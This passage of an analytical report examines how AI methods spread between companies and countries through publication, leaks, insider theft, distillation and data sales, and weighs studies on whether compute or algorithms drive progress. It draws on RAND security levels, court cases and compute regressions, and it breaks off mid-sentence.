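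It is hard to say how much of this was an idea spreading. DeepSeek had GRPO before it could have seen o1, and Moonshot announced a reasoning model with a similarly simple method on the same day as R1, so several companies may already have been close. But Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about this kind of training, which suggests that these competitors had not yet seen how well it worked. OpenAI's announcement probably showed them that an expensive effort would succeed, as Hiroshima had shown other governments.

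No rival released a model equivalent to o1 in the ten months between the first reports of Q* and o1's release. DeepSeek released one about four months after o1 came out. Hiding a result may therefore delay rivals longer than revealing it but hiding the method. However, this is only one case, and rivals had weaker models in 2023, so they might have failed then even with full instructions.

### GPT-3's imitators

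In an earlier case, the opposite happened, and imitators were slow even though the method was published. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020 but did not release its weights. In a study of nine later models for the think tank Rethink Priorities, the researcher Ben Cottier traced how others caught up. The Israeli company AI21 had a closed model of similar size by August 2021. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replica whose weights researchers could get, in May 2022, two years after the paper. Two other attempts, Huawei's PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, fell short of GPT-3.

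Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was access to compute, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering skills. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which few organisations could afford in 2020. He also distinguished diffusion from "multiple discovery", in which two groups reach the same result separately, because withholding a paper does not prevent the latter.

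Imitators took two years to reproduce a model from a published method, but only four months to match a later model whose method was secret. By 2024 they had experience training large models and far more money and chips, so they needed only a hint about the method. Estimates of how long a secret will last therefore need to account for the imitators' experience and resources.

### How much companies still publish

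Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. The Information reported in June 2026 that frontier companies were also publishing less research.

John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues counted papers from all 317 AI companies that had been privately owned and worth more than a billion dollars at some point up to 2025. They included only papers with a company employee as first or corresponding author, according to 许 (2026) in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). Over half the companies had none. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had published five or more such papers.

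These counts show that most of the companies publish little, but they don't show whether the companies publish less than they used to. The counts also omit Google and Meta, whose shares trade publicly, as well as the blog posts and technical reports where AI companies now announce much of their work. The evidence of a decline comes mainly from Stanford HAI's list of facts that companies have stopped disclosing.

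AI companies have strong commercial reasons for secrecy. A drug company can patent a discovery and then publish it, but 许 recounts that Google patented parts of the transformer and nobody paid to use it. Chinese companies have so far published more than American ones, according to an article in *Science* that Roughly Daily quotes. American companies can read those papers, so they probably gain more from Chinese openness than Chinese companies now gain from American openness.

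### What a matched score shows about ideas

According to Epoch AI, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute might keep up by finding better methods first, copying the leader's methods, or training on the outputs of the leader's models. An idea spreads from the leader only in the second case, but readers can't tell the three cases apart from a table of scores.

MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. This suggests that they are not getting complete recipes from American companies, since they would then need fewer trials. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release might still need about three months to train a new model with it. A company that matches its rival sooner than that was probably already working on something similar, although adding a new skill to an existing model can take less time.

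The score lag can be longer or shorter than the time an idea takes to spread. A follower may learn a method at once but wait months for enough chips to use it. Another may distil a leader's model and match its scores without knowing how to train such a model from scratch. Denying know-how through better secrecy would not slow either company much.

Tests can also make followers look closer than they are. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that on any score with a ceiling, the gap between a leader and a follower must eventually shrink to nothing, even if the leader's compute grows faster forever. In symbols, if the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a (greater than 1), then

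P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

where P is the score, C₀ is the compute both start with and t is the number of years. Suppose the leader gets 10% of questions wrong and the follower 40%, a gap of 30 points. Some years later they get 1% and 4% wrong. The gap is now three points, but the follower still makes four times as many mistakes. A user who needs only a good answer most of the time can ignore the difference. Somebody running a task of a thousand steps can't, and on measures with no ceiling, such as the length of task a model can finish, the leader may keep its advantage.

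Measuring the lag in months avoids part of this problem, as does using an index that keeps rising when old tests become too easy. But developers also prepare their models for well-known tests. According to 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks their makers are very good at keeping pace on established benchmarks, but that closed models with similar scores tend to be more reliable and useful.

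AI may also be making rediscovery faster. In September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a mathematical problem can set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison 2026). If the same becomes true of AI research, a company would have to hide which problems it is working on as well as its solutions, and its rivals would need less of a hint than DeepSeek had.

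### The delays beside the early nuclear tests

The next four countries to test a nuclear bomb did so between four years (the Soviet Union) and 19 years (China) after the United States. Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by seven months on average and by 14 months at most, which is less than a third of the Soviet delay.

The comparison exaggerates how much faster AI know-how spreads. The nuclear delays include the years spent making fissile material and, for some countries, a late start, whereas DeepSeek already had chips, staff and a strong model to train further. A closer parallel is an established nuclear power matching a rival's improvement. The United States tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed three years later. AI companies still look several times faster, partly because they can try a new idea in days without building a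 plant first.

A follower in AI also gains less by catching up, because the leader keeps improving its models. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3. In spring 2026, Epoch AI measured a four-month lag for open-weight models. That was a twelfth of the Soviet delay, but it corresponded to a capability gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

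## Security studies and court cases on leaks from AI companies

A company can lengthen these delays by keeping its methods secret. Many people in the industry doubt that an AI company can do this as well as a weapons laboratory did, and AI companies lack most of the powers that the laboratories had. However, the laboratories lost their most important secret despite those powers, and courts have so far confirmed very few thefts from AI companies.

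### How AI companies differ from weapons laboratories

| | Weapons laboratory | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances | The government investigates people before they see secrets | The company makes its own hiring checks |
| Isolation | Fenced sites and closed networks | City offices, home working, conferences and outside software |
| Staff who leave | Secrecy laws bind them for life | They can join a competitor if they leave confidential files behind |
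| Source of money | One government | Investors and customers, who want to see results |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that thousands of people at the leading companies could see the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He thought only dozens of people needed to know the details of any one breakthrough.

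Customers and investors also make secrecy harder. OpenAI's announcement of o1 was good marketing, but rivals learned from it that the approach worked. A California law requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to post documentation about their training data. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that a court refused a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to suspend the law.

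The laboratories were less closed than the table suggests. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, thought the work would go faster if scientists from different groups discussed the whole project, so he held a weekly meeting for them. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was one of the scientists who attended. AI companies face the same trade-off between fast research and limits on who knows what.

### What it would take to guard algorithmic insights

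Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND set out what an AI company would have to do to guard its insights. They drew on published cases and the judgement of 20 experts in AI and security.

They find insights harder to guard than model weights, because insights are compact and exist in many places. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but engineers who apply a method have to know it, so more people have access to it. Experts at RAND's workshop thought somebody could give away the central mechanism of the transformer in a phone call or a chat at a party.

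The study lists 44 ways an outsider might obtain an insight. The experts worried most about people, including employees who talk too freely or are recruited by a foreign intelligence service. They rated several routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs, because these routes depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then define five levels of protection. Each includes the measures of the levels below it and should stop a stronger attacker.

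| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, and exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal classification, separate compartments, no personal devices | Noticeable limits on how people work |
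| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operation, with 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Research networks cut off from the internet, travel rules, remote work only from approved places | Likely to change how the company operates |
| 5 | A leading state's top priority, with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Government-style clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site | Severe, with security put ahead of keeping systems running |

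The main drawback comes from compartments, which limit each researcher to part of the company's knowledge. AI researchers often combine ideas from different areas, but at level 5 nobody is allowed to belong to more than one of the most secret compartments. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that this kind of separation held back covert biological weapons programmes. The RAND study describes the drawbacks but doesn't quantify them, so a company can't use it to work out whether level 4 would slow research by 5% or 50%.

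Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the problem is "not intractable". They think most leading developers may already take many of the measures at levels 1 and 2, and that companies could start on level 3 now. These measures would help against criminals, careless staff and some insiders, but defending against China calls for level 4 or 5, which may need government help and years of preparation. Arnold (2025) likewise warns in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build. Even for level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest only that somebody could "plausibly" claim it would stop most top-priority operations.

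The levels are also expert judgements that nobody has tested against a real intelligence service. Some of the experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, but most of those from intelligence work thought these measures were essential for defending against a state.

### Staff who change jobs

California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, so an engineer can leave one San Francisco AI company and join a rival within days. Trade-secret law still forbids taking confidential files or disclosing specific secrets, but it lets engineers use their general skill, which includes much of their tacit knowledge.

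Aschenbrenner argues that companies could protect their secrets much better, citing quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street. People in that business told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. But many trading firms in New York and Chicago pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for a year or more, and a California court would not enforce such an agreement. Jane Street itself sued two former traders and their new employer in 2024, accusing them of taking a trading strategy, and the parties settled.

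xAI has tested what the courts will do for an AI company. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of taking trade secrets to OpenAI. A federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from any role in generative AI there, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says that he never worked for it.

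xAI then sued OpenAI as well. Its complaint concerned eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and it accused two of them of stealing source code while they were in touch with an OpenAI recruiter, as Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* recounts. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself. xAI tried again with a complaint about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. In June Lin dismissed that too, this time permanently. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

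Lin did not decide whether the former employees took anything valuable. Her rulings show how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible, though it is not impossible. *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in April 2026 another federal judge in California ordered a company that supplies AI training data not to use or disclose confidential information it had allegedly obtained by interviewing and hiring a competitor's employee.

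American courts could enforce rulings against all these companies, but they mostly can't do so against a researcher who moves to Beijing with a method in her head. If the histories of bomb-building are any guide, an experienced person is more useful to a rival than a document.

### Theft by insiders

The best-documented theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.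 He stayed at Google for about eight months after he stopped copying, and downloaded the files to his own computer shortly before he resigned.

The files Ding took described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. In its account, the Justice Department does not mention methods for training a better model. The hardware know-how could be valuable to a country under chip controls, because it would help engineers get more out of the chips they have or design their own.

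In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, found that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out the espionage convictions. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that prosecutors had tied Ding to Chinese companies but not to the Chinese state. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

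The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). Fuchs, by comparison, was sentenced to 14 years. The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling and Ding is appealing against his theft conviction, so the result could still change.

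It is unclear whether anyone in China used the files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese organisations, and accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in the theft or benefiting from it. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and no court has ruled on the dispute.

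### Distillation through a public product

A rival can also learn from a model by using it as a paying customer would. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to give the same ones. For a question x and the strong model's answer y, made up of words y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the weaker model gives to each next word of the answer. If it gives the right word a probability of 10%, that word adds 2.3 to L. At 90%, the word adds only 0.1. The weaker model comes to answer as the stronger one does, but its developer never learns how the stronger one was trained.

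Distilling a stronger model into a weaker one can work very well. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a much smaller model. The model scored 47% on a hard mathematics competition after training by trial and error, and 72.6% after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. But DeepSeek had R1's full written reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's from users, so an outsider distilling a closed model should expect to gain less.

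In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An even split would give each company over five million exchanges, more than six times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. The same month, OpenAI sent a congressional committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of similar methods, according to Mahmood, who testified to the committee in April. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* reports that the American government later claimed Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3.

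No court has tested these accusations, which come from competitors of the accused companies and from a government that wants to restrict those companies. Documents from China support the general picture. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements in November 2026 and found that distillation had spread from academic research into commercial development. The review shows that distillation is common, but not how much of a leading Chinese model's ability comes from it.

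Distillation has no close parallel in the history of nuclear weapons, because weapons laboratories did not let outsiders use their products. An AI company can close suspicious accounts and check who its customers are, but it still has to sell access to its models' answers.

### Sale of training data

Much of the data that now improves AI models comes from specialist companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which hire experts to write tasks and judge answers. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that such American firms are strengthening Chinese models by selling data to their developers, and that Washington has ignored this trade while concentrating on chips.

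Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. The figure is uncertain because it came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who relied on market estimates by executives at the Chinese companies Tencent and ByteDance. Roko's Basilisk also reports that Tencent had a request ready for data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves.

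Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not count raw datasets as algorithmic insights. But a well-designed set of tasks and marking rules contains a good deal of explicit knowledge about how to teach a model a skill. No court has ruled on these sales, because they are ordinary business. Dagher thinks the government could stop them under existing law.

Stopping the sales would not fully protect the data, because an AI company that guards its own network carefully can still lose know-how through a supplier. Hackers broke into Mercor in 2026, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* warned that the breach could weaken an American advantage in specialised data.

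### Aschenbrenner's argument and forecast

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States was guarding the wrong thing. He estimated that better algorithms were roughly tripling effective compute (a factor of 10^0.5) every year. Chip controls might triple the cost of compute for Chinese companies, so he reckoned that a year of leaked ideas would cancel them out. He thought that keeping algorithms secret could, over several years, be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute.

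By his own growth rate, a lead of t years in algorithms is worth

10^(0.5t)

This comes to a factor of 10 after two years and 100 after four. The lead would be that large only if American companies kept their ideas secret for two to four years and Chinese researchers failed to find equivalents in that time. If rivals catch up on ideas within seven months, the lead is only a factor of two.

Aschenbrenner's second reason for thinking that ideas would matter more than chips was that he expected developers to run out of useful text to train on. After that, he thought, a company without the next breakthrough could not improve its model however many chips it had. He expected the breakthrough to come from reinforcement learning and similar methods. He also warned that American companies would leak key secrets to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, or by about June 2026.

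The best candidate for that breakthrough is the training behind o1. DeepSeek had a working equivalent about seven months after he wrote, so China got the idea sooner than he feared. But the public evidence points to OpenAI's announcement and DeepSeek's own earlier work rather than a leak.

No case made public by June 2026 shows a frontier company's main training methods reaching the Chinese government. Ding took his files before Aschenbrenner wrote his forecast, and they concerned computing infrastructure. The xAI suits were about staff moving between American companies, and the distillation campaigns collected models' answers. The forecast is therefore unconfirmed. It is also very hard to refute, because a successful theft might leave no public trace, and one cannot tell from matching scores how a company caught up.

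His argument for accepting slower progress in exchange for security is easier to check. He says that if security slowed every American company by 10%, the country would still be better off keeping 90% of the progress secret than making full-speed progress that China steals immediately. That is true if the choice is between total theft and total secrecy. But if Chinese companies make all their own discoveries, at the pace the Americans kept before they slowed down, the slowdown shortens the American lead by 1.2 months every year and gains nothing. If Chinese companies rely entirely on copied ideas, and security lengthens the copying time from four months to eight, the American lead in research progress grows by 80% even after the slowdown. Chinese companies seem to do some of both, so the case for strict security depends on how much they copy, which nobody outside them knows.

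### Thefts that nobody has found

The known cases almost certainly undercount successful theft. Ding left a trail through his employer's cloud service and advertised his plans to investors, and the judge thought little of his skill. A trained spy would be much harder to catch. The public learned of Ted Hall's spying at Los Alamos only in the 1990s, some fifty years later. A company that discovers a theft may also prefer not to tell customers and investors, and an intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it found out.

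Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China may want to steal model weights, algorithms, chip technology or the tacit knowledge used in training, both to help its own industry and to weaken American companies in world markets. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research and code every night.

MiniMax and Zhipu use a large share of their compute for experiments, which is some evidence against thefts on that scale. It does not rule out smaller thefts, or thefts for the benefit of other companies.

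Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training method is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. China's leading companies have the talent and can buy data from American suppliers, but their founders complain that they lack compute.

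## Statistical and experimental studies of what compute contributes

The argument for chip controls is that a state makes the fissile material for a bomb once, whereas an AI developer needs compute for as long as it wants to compete. Chinese founders' complaints about a lack of compute don't show how much it matters, because the founders may want permission to buy more American chips. Researchers have tested parts of the argument by comparing hundreds of finished models and by training small ones in controlled experiments.

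### Experiments, training and use

Developers need compute for experiments, training and running finished models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on final training runs, which get most of the attention. The rest went on experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. The estimate covers one company in one year, but Epoch AI reports that other laboratories also spend more on research and experiments than on final runs.

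A shortage of chips therefore slows the search for a good method as well as the training run that uses it. Leaked know-how can make up for part of the shortage, because a competitor who learns what works can skip many of the experiments. If 90% of the compute goes on finding the method, a rival who has the complete method could in principle manage with a tenth as much. The reduction would be smaller in practice, since some of that 90% is used to make training data and the method may need changes to suit different chips. Still, a stolen method would help a rival manage with fewer chips, much as the stolen implosion design helped the Soviet Union manage with poor uranium ore.

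Total spending is growing quickly. Josh You calculated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Running models is also becoming part of research. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents that write and run code, valuing the work at the prices customers pay. Each agent is a running copy of a model, so a laboratory short of chips can run fewer agents as well as fewer experiments.

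### How far the contrast with a bomb holds

Bombs need upkeep. The first American bombs used polonium to start the chain reaction, and polonium loses half its radioactivity every 138 days. Many modern warheads use tritium, half of which decays about every 12 years. Explosives and electronics also age, and weapon designers lose their skills without practice. But maintaining an arsenal takes far less material than building one, and a state that loses its uranium supply still has its bombs.

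Trained weights are like a finished bomb in this respect. The file doesn't wear out, and nobody can recall the copies. In a test described by Mantell and Stewart, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone with a copy of the weights will still have that capability, although it will become less useful if software makers deliver fixes faster.

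Chips also last for years, so a country keeps its existing computing power when deliveries stop, but it falls behind as other countries add more. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, a list of the group's findings, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If two countries start with equal compute, and one grows 2.6-fold a year while the other gets no new chips, the second will have 38% as much compute as the first after one year and 15% after two.

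The contrast with a bomb therefore holds for a developer that wants to keep up with its rivals or serve more users, but much less for a government that wants one particular capability and already has the model weights and some chips.

### The study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from ideas. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They then estimated this equation:

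ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is training compute. The period effect δ represents progress that all developers share, and the developer effect ν represents what one company does better than others. The remainder, ε, is particular to the model.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Mertens and colleagues used log-odds because a score can't go above 100%, so extra compute adds fewer points near the top. They estimated β at 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%.

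They used the equation to explain two changes over the period: the rise in the best score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the fall in the compute needed to score at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's much smaller Minitron 4B.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model: 30.2% to 84.6% | Smallest model above 15%: 16.6% to 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
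| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (figures rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, enough by itself to account for its whole improvement over that model. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Minitron, by contrast, used about a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute. Shared progress and better methods at particular companies contributed about equally to that reduction.

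Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores and developers explain 14%, while nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models. Compute's share is much higher at the frontier because compute there grew by a large factor. These results suggest that a rival with few chips can build good small models but will struggle to build the best ones.

### Turning a period effect into a multiple of compute

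The period effect is in units of log-odds, which say little by themselves. Mertens and colleagues convert it by asking how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount. If M is that multiple, then

β log₁₀(M × C) = β log₁₀(C) + δ, so M = 10^(δ/β)

For models released between July 2024 and March 2025, δ is 0.692 relative to the earliest period, which ended in September 2023. A developer in the earliest period would therefore have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times as much compute to get the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the tripling that Aschenbrenner assumed.

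Even if β is exactly right, the standard error of δ implies a range of about 4 to 16 times for the estimate. The effect for the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.702, so the regression shows no shared progress between the middle period and the last. Among the 122 models from major developers, the multiple is only 2.2, and it could be due to chance.

The same conversion works for developers. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 61 times as efficiently. Some of Microsoft and Nvidia's apparent advantage comes from uncounted compute rather than valuable secrets. The study counts only the compute that trained the small model itself, and both companies used larger models to make their small ones. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a bigger model and then distilling the original into it. Microsoft trained its small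 Phi models partly on text that stronger models had written.

For OpenAI, the estimated multiple is about ten, but the error is so large that the true advantage could be zero. The study is therefore least informative about the companies whose secrets a government would most want to guard. Efficiency also varies among models from the same company. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of those models had specialised purposes, but the spread suggests that knowing a company's methods doesn't guarantee a good result.

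### What the regression leaves out

Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. The formula omits experiments, reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while reasoning about a question. Because of that last omission, they excluded ten reasoning models. They report that including these models would have made frontier progress appear less dependent on training compute.

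Reasoning models have become more important since the data ended in March 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. It also found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had usually increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation. Reasoning at length was a new idea that sped up progress, but it also made models use more compute for every answer.

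Several of the most important compute figures are guesses that Mertens and colleagues took from a website, LifeArchitect.ai, because companies such as OpenAI don't publish the size of their models. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the listed compute, the contribution of compute in the table would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the puzzling −1.3 for the model itself would shrink to −0.5. Leaving out all models with figures from that website did not change the overall pattern. The sample is also less varied than 809 models suggests, because many of them are further-trained versions of the same 211 base models.

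The study's biggest limit as evidence on know-how denial is that every developer in the sample could read the same published research. Shared ideas can be essential to every model and still explain little of the difference between models. The study therefore can't show what a rival would lose if governments cut it off from those ideas.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. Their results support that conclusion but do not show that compute would be enough without good algorithms. Separate experiments suggest that the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to distinguish.

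### Algorithmic gains that grow with scale

An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They trained small models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error.

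Most changes saved less than half the compute. A modern transformer with all the improvements needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. At a fairly easy target, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at a harder one that took more compute, it was 29 times as efficient. This happens when error falls faster with compute for one design than for the other. If the avoidable error is aC^(−p) for the old design and bC^(−q) for the new one, the new design matches the old one with C/f(C) operations, where

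f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

The saving is the same at every scale if p and q are equal, and grows with C if q is larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer, 3.7-fold to a better balance between model size and data, and about 2.6-fold to everything else they counted. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations, the decade's algorithmic progress may have amounted to only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips.

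This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy, in which he equated a year of leaked ideas with a threefold increase in compute. If most of the measured gain came from training a published design at ever larger scale, a rival that already uses transformers would lose much less than that by missing a year of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger modern models seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but gains nothing after the first step when compared with an ordinary transformer.

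Their largest model had only 29 million weights, so the 352-fold figure depends on a trend continuing far beyond anything they tested, and a small error in the trend's slope would change the figure a great deal. They also did not test better training data or anything invented after 2023. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. One recent idea may therefore have been worth far more than a typical year's progress, and secrecy would matter most for ideas like that.

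### Ideas that took little compute to find

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers use to develop a new idea. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two strong open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the training runs in the paper that introduced each one. He also recorded how powerful the researchers' hardware was, which is given below in terms of the H100, an advanced Nvidia chip.

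| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into fragments for the model | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Cuts the time chips spend moving data | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training across many chips | Negligible | 50 |

About half the innovations needed no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which was roughly 10²¹ operations. Eight H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would perform that many operations in less than four days. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half the innovations. Barnett concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have more than enough hardware for this work.

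Barnett's totals are incomplete, partly because published papers seldom include the failed attempts that came before them or the later, larger experiments that convinced companies to adopt the idea. He covered only the main phase of training, which excludes the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1, and he couldn't count whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully, so some of these ideas could have been developed with even less compute.

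Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical one will need about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is still a small cluster for a frontier company, but a tight limit on chips could begin to prevent such work.

### Whether compute limits AI research

Barnett's results make chip controls look weak, while those of Gundlach and colleagues make them look strong. The transformer shows how both can be right. Google's researchers developed it on a single machine with eight chips, and it later saved companies hundreds of times as much compute on large training runs. Barnett measured how much compute it took to find the idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute the idea saved, which depended on how many chips the user had.

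A poorly equipped laboratory may therefore find good ideas without being able to tell which they are. An idea whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test, and some ideas that do well in small tests fail in large ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites practitioners who say that such failures are common. Leaked know-how would be especially valuable to a poorly equipped rival, because it could skip the expensive tests if it knew which idea had worked for the leader.

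Scher notes that researchers disagree about how much compute limits research at the frontier, and that nobody has settled the matter publicly. Economists would express the disagreement as one about how easily staff can substitute for compute. A standard formula for research output R is

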